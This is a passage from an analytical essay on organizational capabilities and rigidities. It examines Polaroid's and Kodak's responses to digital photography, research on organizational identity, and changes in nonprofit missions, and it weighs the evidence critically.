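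A company can also know every part of a product and still misunderstand how the parts work together. Rebecca Henderson and Kim Clark (1990) defined an architectural innovation as one that changes these interactions while leaving the basic design of the parts alone. Their main evidence came from the makers of machines that print circuit patterns onto silicon wafers through a mask. In older machines the mask touched the wafer, while newer ones left a tiny gap between them. Kasper Instruments, which made the older type, treated the gap as a small addition. Its rival Canon redesigned how the parts interacted to keep the gap accurate. When Kasper's engineers examined Canon's machine, they dismissed it as a copy of their own.

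Kasper's mistake overlaps with a core rigidity, because experience with the older machine led its engineers to overlook what was new. But a core rigidity is a poor match between a capability and a project, and it doesn't require the change in a product that defines architectural innovation. The HP 150 would have been an awkward project for HP even if personal computers had never changed.

Clayton Christensen argued in the 1990s that well-run companies can fail because they listen to their best customers. Those customers have no use for a new technology that is worse by their standards, so the company gives it little money. Newcomers sell the technology to other buyers and improve it until it is good enough for the company's customers. Engineers at the disk drive maker Seagate built prototypes of a smaller drive in the mid-1980s, but makers of desktop computers wanted more storage, and Seagate's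 managers shelved the project. A new company, Conner Peripherals, sold small drives to makers of portable computers.

Seagate had the skills to build the drive, but it was held back by whom it served and how it chose its investments. Leonard-Barton could have called its method of choosing projects a core rigidity too, because that method was part of its managerial systems. The remedy is different, though, because an HP team could learn what computer buyers wanted by talking to them, whereas Seagate already knew what its customers wanted and its problem came from acting on that knowledge.

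Seagate's case complicates the popular advice to stay close to customers. Atuahene-Gima (2005), in *Resolving the Capability–Rigidity Paradox in New Product Innovation*, found support for the idea that market orientation (roughly, paying close attention to customers and competitors) helps firms exploit existing skills without becoming rigid. This fits HP's DeskJet better than it fits Seagate. The difference may be that HP's designers listened to people the company did not yet serve, while Seagate listened to its existing customers.

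### Newspapers and digital media

In a study of how American newspapers responded to digital media, Clark Gilbert (2005) tested the common assumption that managers will respond to a new technology that threatens an old business once they take the threat seriously. He distinguished resource rigidity, a failure to change what an organization spends money on, from routine rigidity, a failure to change how it uses that money.

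A sense of threat reduced the first and increased the second. Managers who feared that digital media would destroy their business were willing to invest heavily in it, but they also tightened central control, experimented less and relied more on what the newspaper already had. Their websites therefore tended to resemble the printed newspaper and do little that print could not.

Judged by spending alone, the threatened newspapers would have seemed to be adapting well. Firestone's rush into radial tires, as Sull describes it, would have looked just as good.

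The newspapers did better when outsiders influenced the early decisions and the online business was separate from the print one. Under those conditions, managers tended to see digital media as an opportunity as well as a threat, and were more willing to try something different. But Gilbert studied only a small number of newspapers. Newspapers with more imaginative managers may also have been more likely to bring in outsiders and set up a separate business, in which case the managers themselves partly explain the better results.

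### Process management in the photography industry

Companies sometimes strengthen their routines on purpose through process management, which means mapping how work gets done, removing waste and variation, and making sure everyone follows the improved version. Many companies seek certification under ISO 9000, a family of international standards for documenting and following procedures. Hannan and Freeman argue that outsiders reward evidence of reliability and accountability, which such a certificate provides.

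Mary Benner and Michael Tushman (2002) used these certificates to measure process management in photography and paint companies, and patents to measure innovation. They treated a patent as exploitative to the extent that it drew on patents the company already owned or had cited before. As companies did more process management, they produced more exploitative patents, and these made up a larger share of their total. Benner and Tushman concluded that exploitation was crowding out exploration.

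A higher share of exploitative patents would not by itself prove that standardizing work reduces exploration. If a company goes from 10 exploitative and 10 exploratory patents a year to 30 and 10, the exploitative share rises from half to three-quarters, but the company is exploring as much as before. Companies with stable technology may also have more reason to standardize their work, and they would mostly patent refinements even if they didn't.

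Benner's 2009 study of the photography industry provides a more direct test, because it examined how companies responded to digital cameras. Established companies that did more process management tended to respond more slowly. They may still have been right to adopt it, since it may have made their film and cameras cheaper and better for years. Process management improved the work that the companies had already mapped but hindered work that nobody had planned for.

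### Recognizing a core rigidity in advance

One objection is that researchers call something a core rigidity only after it has done harm. If the HP 150 had sold as well as the DeskJet, a historian might have praised next-bench design for producing a computer that engineers loved. A strategy+business review of Leonard-Barton's 1995 book says the trick for a technology company is knowing when its competencies have become rigidities. According to the review, the book criticizes companies such as IBM for being too self-satisfied or too timid to see trouble coming. Those faults are easy to find in a company already in trouble, but a successful company with the same faults might get credit for its confidence or caution.

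Later researchers made the problem worse by borrowing Leonard-Barton's paradox without her four dimensions. *Core Rigidities of Knowledge Set in Product Development* (Huang and Fukushima, 2016) criticizes subsequent studies for treating core rigidities simply as the bad side of capabilities and paying little attention to her framework. AcaWiki similarly notes that many authors cite her article as a sort of disclaimer. Nobody can identify a rigidity before it does harm if it is defined only as whatever is bad about a capability.

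Managers or researchers can use the four dimensions to make a prediction before a project begins. They can list the skills, technical systems, managerial systems and values that the project needs, and compare them with what the company has. At HP, they could have determined whether the engineer at the next bench resembled the likely buyer of a personal computer before anyone built a prototype.

To test such predictions, researchers would have to rate many projects at the start and then wait to see which failed. Suppose they rate 20 projects as a good match with the company's capabilities and 20 as a poor one. If 5 of the good matches and 12 of the poor ones fail, the ratings helped predict failure. A historian who studied only the 17 failures would never learn about the 8 poor matches that succeeded, and might, with hindsight, also find a rigidity in the 5 good matches that failed.

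*THE TWO SIDES OF THE COIN* (2004) takes a related approach to a whole industry. It argues that core competence has not been defined clearly enough to yield falsifiable predictions, and proposes a definition that draws on structural inertia and founding imprints. Among firms that entered the Italian car industry, core competence was an advantage for those that arrived with relevant capabilities, but a source of inertia and obsolescence when firms had to alter those capabilities substantially. Counting failures across an industry avoids the bias of studying only famous failures. But deciding which changes were substantial has the same hindsight problem as deciding which are core.

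Other warning signs may appear inside an organization before the market reacts. In *Core competences as meta-narratives*, Koch treats core competences as overarching stories about an organization, bound up with knowledge and power, and argues that this lets us tell competences from rigidities without relying only on the market. One might look at whether people settle arguments by appealing to what the company has always been good at. It is easier to count how many of each department's suggestions are rejected. Before the DeskJet went on sale, HP's designers rejected 16 of the 21 changes that marketing suggested. A high rejection rate could also mean that the suggestions were bad, but HP settled the question by sending the designers to shoppers, who made the same complaints.

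Whoever makes these judgments needs some distance from the capability. The atlas publisher's cartographers could list the skills and software that a traffic app needs, but they might not list a tolerance for errors, because they would not think a good map could need it.

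## Polaroid's digital imaging technology and its film business model

Polaroid, the American maker of instant cameras, started digital imaging research in 1981 and had an advanced camera prototype by 1993, yet it went bankrupt in 2001. This history is hard to reconcile with the view that established companies fail because they cannot learn new skills. In *Capabilities, cognition, and inertia*, an in-depth study of Polaroid's response to digital imaging, Tripsas and Gavetti (2000) concluded that managers' beliefs directed where the company searched for opportunities, and so which skills it built.

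### Two beliefs from the film business

Edwin Land founded Polaroid in 1937 and demonstrated instant photography in 1947. From the late 1940s to the late 1970s, sales grew by 23 percent a year and profits by 17 percent, according to Davies's *Polaroid*, a set of MIT lecture slides on Tripsas and Gavetti's article. The company spent eight and a half years and $500 million on the SX-70, a 1972 camera that ejected a print that developed in the light. Its managers believed that large, long-term research projects led to great products, which created their own markets. They saw little need for market research.

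They also believed that the money in photography came from consumables. Polaroid sold cameras at or below cost and made its profit on film. Kodak's film business worked similarly. This belief was accurate for Polaroid as long as customers had to keep buying film.

### From the first research group to bankruptcy

Polaroid added a microelectronics laboratory in 1986, and by 1989 digital imaging accounted for more than 40 percent of its research and development spending. In the Tuck School of Business's *The Business Case For An Open Mind*, Gavetti recalls that the digital group first tried to make an electronic version of the instant camera, in a project code-named PIF, for "printing in the field". Neither the sensors nor the printing technology was good enough for a consumer product, so the group turned to a digital camera without a printer. By 1993 it had a working consumer prototype with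 a resolution of about a million pixels, arguably the first of its kind.

Polaroid did not release its first digital camera, the PDC-2000, until 1996. EPI-Centre was surprised that a company so experienced in instant photography had sold nothing digital before then except some scanners. According to the Digital Camera Museum's *Polaroid PDC-2000*, the version with 40 megabytes of storage cost $3,695, and most of the cameras went to photography studios. By 1996, digital imaging took 66 percent of research and development spending. But in 1997 established products still brought in more than 90 percent of revenue, and Davies puts digital imaging's losses at $120 million to $130 million.

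In 1995, Gary DiCamillo became Polaroid's first chief executive from outside the company, and that December Polaroid announced 1,300 job cuts (Los Angeles Times, *OTHER NEWS*, 1995). Polaroid also began to use other companies' technology. Intel announced a deal in which Polaroid would sell an inexpensive camera for personal computers with Intel's chips and software. Polaroid (2000) reported selling more than 400,000 digital cameras in 1999, which made it the leading digital brand in American mass-market stores.

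Polaroid's sales in the first quarter of 2001 were 18 percent lower than a year earlier, and it lost $38 million, according to Twice. The company announced 950 job cuts in February and another 2,000 in June, then filed for bankruptcy protection on October 12.

### How a belief about profit shaped the company's skills

Polaroid's belief in research helped it enter digital imaging. Developing a better sensor was the kind of technical challenge the company liked, so managers could fund a laboratory without questioning how Polaroid made money.

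The conflict came when the research produced something to sell. The digital group thought ordinary digital cameras were the future of photography. Senior managers, who had the authority to decide, wanted a product that fitted the film business model. A PIF camera would have done so because it used up print material, which an ordinary digital camera did not.

Senior managers preferred projects such as Helios, a medical imaging system that used a digital laser to produce X-ray pictures on dry film. Each machine cost $50,000, and hospitals would have to keep buying film for it. Gavetti says senior managers made the digital group turn to Helios after rejecting its camera. But The Christian Science Monitor's *Polaroid Waits for Research Payoff* reported in May 1993 that the first Helios machines had shipped a month earlier. Helios must have been well advanced when the camera prototype was ready,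 and the two projects had probably competed for people and money for some time.

Without a digital camera on sale, Polaroid got little practice at developing electronic products quickly and cheaply, or at selling them. These skills mattered more as prices fell. The PDC-2000 cost $3,695 in 1996, while Polaroid's consumer megapixel camera had a list price of $299 in early 2000. That drop took less than half as long as Polaroid had spent developing the SX-70.

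Acting on such a belief can also create evidence for it. Managers who doubt that cameras can make money delay a camera, which then arrives late and expensive, and its poor sales seem to prove them right. In Leonard-Barton's terms, Polaroid's rigidity was in how it chose projects, while its scientists' skills carried over fairly well to digital sensors.

Inability to learn may still explain part of the delay. Polaroid had spent decades on slow work in chemistry and optics, and a company used to eight-year projects might have struggled to make electronics quickly even if its managers had wanted to.

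Events after 1995 count against this being the whole explanation. Polaroid was selling hundreds of thousands of digital cameras a year within about four years of launching its first, partly by buying technology from outside the company.

### Flexible about technology, rigid about the business model

In a 1985 Polaroid chart, shown in The National's *How Polaroid's deep faith in research helped lead to its downfall* (2021), everything converges on one box labeled "Instant Hard Copy". Polaroid's managers were willing to replace the chemistry, the optics and the sensor, as long as the customer got a print.

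Polaroid was also open about where technology was going. In 1993 a spokesman told The Christian Science Monitor that photography made up 95 percent of the business and that its share would fall to not much more than half within a decade. Polaroid planned to use its film profits to pay for the move into digital imaging.

This flexibility had limits. Fierstein recounts in *Epilogue* that Polaroid flatly refused Hitachi's offer to work together on a filmless camera. The company was apparently more willing to invent a new technology than to share someone else's, at least until the deal with Intel.

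Polaroid's belief about consumables also weakened a little under DiCamillo. The company priced its new, cheap instant cameras to make more profit on the cameras because it expected their owners to use less film. In Intel's announcement, a Polaroid vice president said that many computer users mainly wanted pictures for e-mail and web pages, which need no prints.

But the main strategy still depended on prints. *Polaroid* (D'Aveni and Mims, 2001) describes hybrid cameras, developed with partners such as Olympus, that took digital pictures and printed instant photos. In June 2001, DiCamillo said the company had to focus on two digital printing technologies, Opal and Onyx, while running the instant film business to generate cash (CBS News).

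The emphasis on prints continued after an outsider took charge, which suggests that it was more than one leader's attachment to the past. The belief may still have been rational, since a newcomer might have looked at the accounts and reached the same conclusion. Polaroid's digital group disagreed but could not overrule senior managers. In *Cognition and Hierarchy*, Gavetti (2005) argues that research on capabilities had neglected both beliefs and hierarchy.

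### Whether Polaroid could have made money on digital cameras

Polaroid had a well-known brand, a strong position in sensors and a market that was about to grow. Polaroid's *Digital v. Film*, part of a camera manual, shows worldwide digital camera sales rising fourteenfold in five years.

| Year | Digital cameras sold (millions) | Film cameras sold (millions) | Digital share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1999 | 5.5 | 67 | 8% |
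| 2000 | 11 | 71 | 13% |
| 2001 | 18.5 | 66 | 22% |
| 2002 | 30.5 | 63 | 33% |
| 2003 | 50 | 57 | 47% |
| 2004 | 78 | 49 | 61% |

A growing market can still be unprofitable. A study described by strategy+business counted 83 firms that introduced 682 consumer digital cameras in the United States between 1991 and 2006. Polaroid's digital cameras were mostly high-volume models with modest specifications, according to Imaging Resource's *Polaroid files Chapter 11, seeks buyer!* (2001). Even if all 400,000 digital cameras it sold in 1999 had cost $299, they would have brought in about $120 million, or 6 percent of its sales that year.

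The senior managers may have been right that digital cameras were less profitable than film and still wrong to hold them back. If an instant camera sells at cost and its owner then buys ten packs of film a year for four years, at a profit of $5 a pack, the company earns $200 from that customer. A $300 digital camera with a 10 percent margin earns it $30. But if the customer is going to give up instant film anyway, the company's choice is between $30 and nothing. It should sell the digital camera, although it would need nearly seven of these sales to replace the profit from one instant camera customer. A company built on film profits might therefore have to become much smaller even if it made every decision correctly.

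The belief in consumables also held for digital photography, since people who printed their pictures at home had to keep buying ink and paper. Taipei Times (2001) lists Polaroid's absence from the booming home printer business among the company's mistakes. A manager who believed only that consumables make money could have entered that business. Polaroid seems to have held a narrower belief, that the consumable should be an instant print made with its own technology.

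It was also hard to judge when to launch. Fortune's *THE NEW LOOK OF PHOTOGRAPHY* (1991) predicted that electronic imaging would replace film in the 1990s, but film cameras still outsold digital ones by more than six to one in 2000. If Polaroid had launched its prototype in 1993, it might have gained valuable experience or lost money for years on a camera few consumers could afford.

### Other causes of the bankruptcy

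Instant photography was in decline long before digital cameras became common. Polaroid's annual instant camera sales fell from about 7.3 million in the early 1980s to 3.5 million by 1988 (Los Angeles Times, *Takeover Rumors Fly*). Customers were turning to easier-to-use 35-millimeter cameras and to shops that developed film within an hour. Fierstein writes that the number of local photo labs grew from 1,000 to 14,000 during the 1980s.

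Polaroid also borrowed heavily in 1988 to fight off a takeover by the investor group Shamrock Holdings. When it filed for bankruptcy, it listed debts of $948.4 million, and $360 million in bank loans was due the next month. With less debt, it might have shrunk along with the market for instant film instead of going bankrupt. The takeover fight cannot fully explain the bankruptcy, however, because in 1991 Kodak paid Polaroid $925 million for infringing its patents, nearly as much as Polaroid owed ten years later.

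High costs made the debt harder to carry. One analyst told Taipei Times that the sales staff had grown from 140 people in 1972 to 800 in 1998, much faster than sales. Helios also failed, after technical problems gave Kodak time to take the market with a rival dry film. Helios fitted the film business model and still lost money, which complicates any simple account of the case.

Some accounts trace Polaroid's decline to earlier causes. *The Polaroid Promise*, a paper based on company archives and interviews with former employees, argues that Polaroid's failure to keep its social commitments contributed to the decline. In an account on the Cambridge Judge Business School website, Munir blames technical decisions whose effects spread through the company's production and supply network.

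### What one company's history can establish

Polaroid's bankruptcy is a poor test of Tripsas and Gavetti's argument because it depended so much on debt. Their article appeared the year before the filing, so they did not build their explanation around the bankruptcy. The years between the prototype and the first camera on sale are better evidence, because Polaroid had the technology and people who wanted to sell it, but senior managers objected because of the business model.

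The Polaroid case refutes the claim that established firms miss a new technology only when they cannot master it. We cannot tell from it how often beliefs are the obstacle, or how Polaroid would have done with different ones. Answering those questions requires comparing firms that faced the same technology but held different beliefs. The study of 83 camera makers from photography, computers and consumer electronics partly does this. Firms from the same industry held similar beliefs about which features of a digital camera were most valuable. This suggests that a company's past shapes what its managers expect customers to want. However, similar beliefs could also reflect similar skills, since a firm that is good at lenses has a sound reason to focus on zoom.

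## Organizational identity as a source of resistance

Polaroid's managers had firm beliefs about how their company made money. People also have beliefs about what kind of organization they belong to, and these can make them resist even a profitable change. In 1985 Stuart Albert and David Whetten introduced the idea of organizational identity, an organization's answer to the question "who are we?" Talking About Organizations' *Stuart Albert* describes it as the sum of claims about what is central to the organization, what distinguishes it from others, and what connects it to its past. Some later researchers define it more broadly, as what both members and outsiders believe is central, distinctive and lasting about the organization.

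### Identity, image, culture and mission

Several similar terms are easy to confuse with identity.

| Term | Meaning | At an imaginary lifeboat service |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | What members and outsiders hold to be central, distinctive and lasting | Volunteers who will go out for anyone in trouble at sea |
| Image | What members believe outsiders think of the organization | Brave but old-fashioned |
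| Culture | Members' shared habits and values | Crews drop everything when the alarm sounds, and nobody boasts about a rescue |
| Mission statement | The purpose the organization declares | To save lives at sea |
| Business model | How it pays for its work | Legacies and street collections |

Suppose the service started paying its crews so that one was always on duty. It might save more lives, which is its stated mission, and the legacies might cover the wages. But many volunteers and donors would still feel that it had become a different organization.

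*Escaping the Identity Trap*, by Hamid Bouchikhi and John Kimberly in MIT Sloan Management Review, argues that anything an organization can change without altering its essence is not part of its identity. For example, a manufacturer that teaches its workers to care more about quality has changed its culture but is still a manufacturer. Bouchikhi and Kimberly also point out that organizations base their identities on different things, such as instant film for Polaroid, location for the chocolate maker Hershey, and quality programs without commercials for the American broadcaster PBS. An identity often reflects the founders' values, and people may take it for granted until a proposal conflicts with it.

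### How an identity could block change

Mary Tripsas argues in *Technology, Identity, and Inertia Through the Lens of "The Digital Photography Company"* (2009) that members notice and interpret events in ways that fit their organization's identity, and so may miss opportunities that don't fit. But many organizations that were slow to change, including Firestone and Polaroid, had noticed the opportunity. People can also overlook a technology for other reasons, such as customers not asking for it. Her argument about interpretation is more convincing, because two organizations can notice the same event and disagree about what kind of problem it is.

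People also use their organization's identity to judge the options they do notice. When laser surgery emerged as a possible substitute for glasses, Luxottica, the maker of Ray-Ban sunglasses, decided not to pursue it. An executive told Tripsas, for her newspaper column *When Names Change to Protect the Future* (2009), that Luxottica was an eyewear company and that its best opportunities were in its core business. Bausch & Lomb, which made contact lenses but defined itself as an eye health company, developed its own laser treatment.

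However, the two companies may have made their decisions for sound commercial reasons and only described them in terms of identity. Luxottica knew how to design and sell frames, but that knowledge is of little use in making surgical lasers. To show that identity mattered, a researcher would need to compare companies with similar skills and customers but different ideas of what they were.

A change that conflicts with an organization's identity may feel like a betrayal to its members, and Hannan and Freeman expected opposition to be especially strong in organizations built on moral commitment. *Rekindling the Flame* quotes the view that some inertia in a shared identity is desirable, because the identity gives people a sense of self and meaning. Outsiders can object too. When news got out that the trust controlling Hershey was talking to potential buyers, local unions, community leaders and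 politicians opposed the sale, and the trust abandoned it. But a union that fears losing jobs would oppose a sale whatever it thought of the company's identity.

Other outsiders may simply be confused. In 1999 Ezra Zuckerman found that American companies' shares traded at a discount when the analysts who specialized in their industries did not cover them. Investors seem to have trouble valuing a company that doesn't fit a familiar category, although the discount may also arise because such companies are harder to run. The confusion doesn't have to last. Customers had little difficulty accepting Apple as a phone maker after it introduced the iPhone and dropped "Computer" from its name in 2007.

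### "The digital photography company"

Tripsas's main evidence is a case study of one company, which she calls Linco, over its whole life. Linco made memory cards for digital cameras and thought of itself as "the digital photography company". This identity gave it a clear purpose while the digital camera market was growing. But Linco was slow to enter the market for USB flash drives, which store any kind of computer file. According to strategy+business' *The Role of Identity in Organizational Evolution*, Linco nearly missed its chance to move from photography into the broader market for digital storage.

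The case is useful because other explanations for the delay are relatively weak. USB drives and camera memory cards both store data on flash memory chips, so the new product did not make Linco's skills worthless. It also threatened Linco's business model less than digital cameras threatened Polaroid's, since Linco made money on both products by selling the device itself. The new product mainly changed what kind of company Linco was. Tripsas calls such a technology identity-challenging, meaning that it departs from what people expect of an organization with that identity.

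Linco's identity was hard to change deliberately because, as Tripsas found, an identity becomes tied to routines, procedures and beliefs inside and outside the company. For example, a company that designs its products for photographers and sells them through camera shops may have to change its research, sales force and advertising before office workers think of buying from it. Linco did eventually change, in what strategy+business calls a painful evolution, and in March 2006 it agreed to merge into a much larger company.

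Linco's delay may have been reasonable. A small company with limited money often has good reason to concentrate on one market, and Linco might have done worse in photography if it had pursued every use of flash memory. The case shows how an identity can slow a company down, but we can't tell from it whether Linco would have been better off with a broader one.

### When identity prompted action

Jane Dutton and Janet Dukerich (1991) studied the Port Authority of New York and New Jersey, whose identity first delayed a response and then encouraged one. The Port Authority ran airports, bridges, tunnels, a bus terminal and the World Trade Center. Its staff most often described it as a professional organization with technical expertise, not a social services agency. They also thought of it as ethical, committed to the region and good at fixing things.

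*Real World Case Study*, from Sarah Hollingsworth's textbook *Organizational Communication*, recounts how growing numbers of homeless people took shelter in the Port Authority's Manhattan bus terminal from 1982. Many had lost their rooms when owners closed cheap hotels to profit from a rising property market. The Port Authority treated them as a police matter and used an anti-loitering law to remove them. By 1985 homeless people were also living in its airports and the World Trade Center. Managers began to budget for the problem and looked for social services agencies to take people in, but they still wanted to get them out of the buildings.

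In 1987 the city repealed the anti-loitering law, and crack cocaine was driving more people onto the streets. The police union, which was in a contract dispute, spread stories that made the Port Authority look inhumane. The Port Authority set up a central team on homelessness, and in 1988 it paid to build two drop-in centers. When the city was reluctant to run them, Port Authority staff became increasingly resigned to doing the work themselves, and even felt heroic about it. By 1989 they saw the Port Authority as a quiet advocate for the homeless.

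Dutton and Dukerich argue that members judge their organization partly by how they believe outsiders see it. Staff who thought of the Port Authority as ethical could not easily accept a reputation for cruelty. They first saw homelessness as somebody else's job because they thought of the Port Authority as a technical organization, but later came to see it as the Port Authority's job because they also thought of it as the region's problem-solver.

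This makes it hard to use identity for prediction. In 1982, an observer who knew every trait that staff mentioned could have predicted either evictions or shelters. Bad publicity and the repeal of the law might also have forced any landlord to act. The Port Authority's identity may better explain the form of its response, since a landlord with no sense of duty to the region could have hired more guards. The Port Authority also did not have to change its core. It added drop-in centers to a transport business that continued much as before, so the case is weak evidence that an identity can help an organization through a core change.

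### Labels that last while their meaning changes

Albert and Whetten define organizational identity as lasting. Gioia, Schultz and Corley (2000), in *Organizational identity, image, and adaptive instability*, argue that it is fairly fluid, and that this helps organizations change. On their account, the labels members use to describe their organization last, but members keep revising what those labels mean, often because outsiders' impressions conflict with their own. Members can then accept considerable change without feeling that the organization has become a different one.

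The records company Iron Mountain relied on something like this. When Richard Reese took charge in 1981, it stored vital documents underground, partly in an old iron mine, and clients rarely asked for them. Reese added computer backup tapes, which clients needed more often, and told employees that they were an "R&D" company, for "retrieval and delivery". In 2001 Iron Mountain began to back up digital records. Reese emphasized service and trust throughout, but being trustworthy came to include restoring clients' e-mail as well as guarding boxes in a mine.

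Employees can reinterpret a company's label without persuading investors to do the same. Iron Mountain's revenue from digital services almost doubled between 2005 and 2008, but Reese told Tripsas that many shareholders would have preferred the company to stay with physical storage. In 2011 it sold much of its digital business.

A changing identity can also be hard on members. In *Identity ambiguity and change in the wake of a corporate spin-off* (2004), Corley and Gioia studied a successful unit of a Fortune 100 company as it became independent. The labels members used to describe the unit changed, as did the meanings of those labels. For a time, members were unsure what their organization was, and they felt overloaded by change. The unit had lost its parent company as well as its old identity, so it is hard to tell how much of the strain came from each loss.

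Each side may be right about a different kind of label. "Trust" and "service" fit almost any business, so members can easily stretch them. "The digital photography company" excludes most of the products a maker of flash memory could sell. If this is correct, organizations with specific identities should resist change more than those with vague ones, though a vague identity may help them less in choosing between opportunities. Managers can also replace a specific label on paper, as Kodak did more than once, more easily than employees and customers can forget it.

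Few studies have tested predictions like this. *The Identity Conundrum and an Expanded Framework of Organizational Identity* (2021) notes that such research is still uneven after more than three decades, and attributes this largely to the lack of a clear definition. A researcher who studies the words an organization uses may find a lasting identity, while one who studies what members mean by those words may find a changing identity in the same organization.

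The Stanford study of young companies treated the founder's employment model as part of a company's identity. Companies that changed this model failed more often, but changing it also disrupts how people work, so the loss of identity may not have caused the higher failure rate.

### How nonprofit missions change

Mission statements are easier to compare than identities because most nonprofits write them down. In *The Effect of Networks on Organizational Missions*, Koch, Galaskiewicz and Pierson (2014) tracked the missions of 155 charities in Minneapolis–St. Paul between 1980 and 1992. They recorded which of nine activities, such as housing or education, each statement mentioned and which of 13 groups of people the charity said it served.

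The mission statements partly reflected what the charities did. Interviewers asked managers about their charity's activities before asking for its mission. In all seven areas that the researchers could compare, charities that mentioned an activity in their mission statement were more likely to say they provided it. The match was close for culture and recreation but loose for education and science.

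Missions were also stable. The best predictor of whether a charity would mention an activity or a group was whether it had done so four years earlier. But charities tended to become more like their partners, meaning the charities with which they exchanged information, staff, clients or facilities, or whose managers they knew. Koch and colleagues' model implies that a typical charity that did not mention an activity in 1984 had about a 2 percent chance of adding it by 1988 if none of its partners mentioned it, and about 6 percent if half did. If the charity already mentioned the activity, its chance of keeping it was about 75 percent if none of its partners mentioned it and 92 percent if half did.

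Partners can influence a charity by telling it about unmet needs or new sources of money, or by cooperating with it in ways that require both sides to adjust. This influence is closer to Gioia and colleagues' view than to the idea that members filter out whatever doesn't fit the organization's identity. But charities that adopt their partners' missions end up competing with them and lose some of the distinctiveness that is supposed to be part of an identity.

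Charities that work together often face the same problems, which could also explain the pattern. If homelessness rises in one part of a city, several charities there may respond independently, and the last to do so will seem to have copied the others. In separate analyses, the link with partners' missions was statistically significant for six of nine groups of beneficiaries but only three of eight activities.

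Koch and colleagues found almost no link between a charity's sources of funding and its later mission, and concluded that mission did not follow money, but their test could have missed changes in mission. They had predicted that charities which relied on donations would change their missions more often, but they tested whether such charities were more likely to mention a given activity or group four years later. A charity that drops housing and takes up legal aid to please a donor mentions as many activities as before, so such changes could cancel out. Analyzing each activity separately would reveal a change if donors all pushed in the same direction, but not if they wanted different things. Koch and colleagues also cite a survey in which nearly a quarter of respondents admitted changing priorities or goals to obtain a particular contribution.

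Missions may also look more stable than they were, because the study covers only charities that lasted. Interviewers spoke to 229 charities at the start, and about a third had dropped out by 1996. If changing its mission made a charity more likely to close, many of those that changed would be missing from the data. In the earlier Toronto study, charities that changed their goals were no more likely to fail than those that didn't, which gives some reason to think this bias was small.

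## Kodak and Fujifilm after the collapse of film

Kodak and Fujifilm were the world's two largest makers of photographic film. World demand for color film peaked around 2000 and fell by about 90 percent over the next ten years. Kodak filed for bankruptcy protection in January 2012, while Fujifilm survived as a maker of office copiers, medical equipment and materials for flat screens.

Willy Shih, who ran Kodak's digital camera business from 1997 to 2003, writes in MIT Sloan Management Review's *The Real Lessons From Kodak's Decline* that management constantly tracked how fast digital photography was replacing film. He rejects the usual explanation that Kodak invented the digital camera in 1975 and then ignored it to protect its film sales. Shih has his own record to defend, but research in Kodak's archives largely supports his claim that management was watching the shift.

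For *Kodak's Surprisingly Long Journey Towards Strategic Renewal*, Vinokurova and Kapoor (2022) interviewed 27 of Kodak's former decision-makers, including Shih, and read decades of annual reports, regulatory filings, speeches and internal documents. They found limited evidence of inertia. *The Problem of Sustaining a Successful Enterprise*, their reworked version of the paper (2025, *Business History Review*), reaches a similar conclusion but changes parts of the explanation.

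### The camera Kodak did not sell

Steve Sasson, a Kodak engineer, finished the first portable digital camera in 1975. It weighed about eight pounds and took 10,000-pixel black-and-white pictures. Managers worried that digital cameras would take sales from film. They also doubted that customers wanted to look at photos on a television screen, and thought the pictures were too coarse and the camera too expensive. Kodak patented the invention but did not sell it.

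A company with no film to protect might also have decided against selling a consumer electronic camera in the 1980s. In 1982 Kodak's chief executive estimated that an electronic camera would need 18.5 million sensor elements to record as much information as a frame of Kodak's 35-millimeter film. Sony, which did not make film, showed a prototype electronic camera in 1981 with 279,300 pixels and an expected price of about $660. When Sony launched it in the United States in 1987, it cost $4,000, and the main market had shifted from families to newspapers. Kodak may have feared for its film sales, but Sony's experience suggests that a consumer camera would have failed in those years anyway.

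### What Kodak did about digital photography

Kodak forecast in 1978 that digital photography would replace film in the 2000s. This was about right, since digital cameras began to outsell film cameras between 2002 and 2004, depending on the count. From the early 1980s, Kodak put a third of its research budget into digital technology. Its total research spending was usually 5 to 6 percent of sales, similar to Fujifilm's.

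The research led to many products. In 1986 Kodak built the first image sensor with more than a million pixels. In 1991 it launched a digital camera for professionals at $20,000 or more, and by 1994 it had sold 974 cameras in that series. It also designed and made the QuickTake 100, a $749 camera that Apple sold from 1994. The 2022 draft puts the QuickTake's sales at 40,000 and calls them a disappointment to Apple. The published article puts them at 80,000 in the first year, eight times as many digital cameras as all companies had sold until then. By 2004 Kodak had the largest share of the American digital camera market.

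Kodak also followed much of the usual advice on how to change a large company. It set up separate digital units from 1984 and gave employees seed money for start-ups. It hired two chief executives from outside, George Fisher from Motorola in 1993 and Antonio Perez, formerly of Hewlett-Packard, who took charge in 2005. In the mid-1990s Fisher and his finance chief looked for a buyer for Kodak and held talks with Xerox, Intel and Procter & Gamble, among others.

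Vinokurova and Kapoor's method probably makes Kodak look somewhat more active than it was. They identified 24 key decisions between 1972 and 2007: five leadership changes, ten product launches, and nine corporate moves such as acquisitions. They drew these mainly from letters to shareholders, and chose products that the letters presented as innovative or leading. Companies rarely highlight products they decided not to sell in such letters, so the list leaves out the decision to shelve Sasson's camera.

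Vinokurova and Kapoor also looked for a fixed identity in the business description that Kodak had to file each year with the American financial regulator. The text hardly changed from 1971 to 1993. Kodak then rewrote it repeatedly, defining its industry as "infoimaging" under one chief executive and emphasizing "graphic communications" under the next. They see these revisions as a search for a new identity.

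However, the same filings could support the opposite conclusion. The description stayed almost the same for 22 years, during which Kodak forecast the decline of film and bought a drug company. It changed only after an outsider took over. A company must also update its filing when it sells a division, so new wording is weak evidence that employees had come to see Kodak differently.

### How a busy company can still be inert

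A company can spend money and launch products and still be structurally inert, as Firestone was. In Gilbert's terms, Kodak clearly avoided resource rigidity, because it changed what it spent money on. It is harder to show that Kodak also avoided routine rigidity by changing how it used the money.

Kodak's hybrid products are the most ambiguous evidence. With the Photo CD, introduced in 1992, customers took pictures on film and paid about $20 for a disc of digital copies, which they could view on television with a $350 to $500 player. The Advanced Photo System of 1996, developed with Fujifilm and three other Japanese companies, added digital features to a new kind of film camera. The companies expected to sell eight million cameras in 1997 and sold fewer than half that many. Kodak's Cineon system let moviemakers edit digitally, but they still shot on film and transferred the edited movie back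 to film.

Vinokurova and Kapoor count these products as attempts at renewal. Film offered far better pictures at the time. A Photo CD image had about 18 million pixels, while one from a cheap digital camera had 0.3 million. But the products also kept customers buying film, much as Polaroid's digital plans kept them buying prints. Kodak might have launched them because they served its customers well or because it could not imagine a business without film.

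In the 2022 draft, the case that most resembles inertia is Kodak's copier business. Kodak introduced its Ektaprint copier in 1975, and a future chief executive of Xerox wrote that it was as if an atomic bomb had dropped on his company. But Kodak was used to selling through dealers, while copier companies leased machines directly to customers and charged by the copy. According to the draft, Kodak's managers hesitated partly for this reason and did not build a national sales and service organization that could challenge Xerox.

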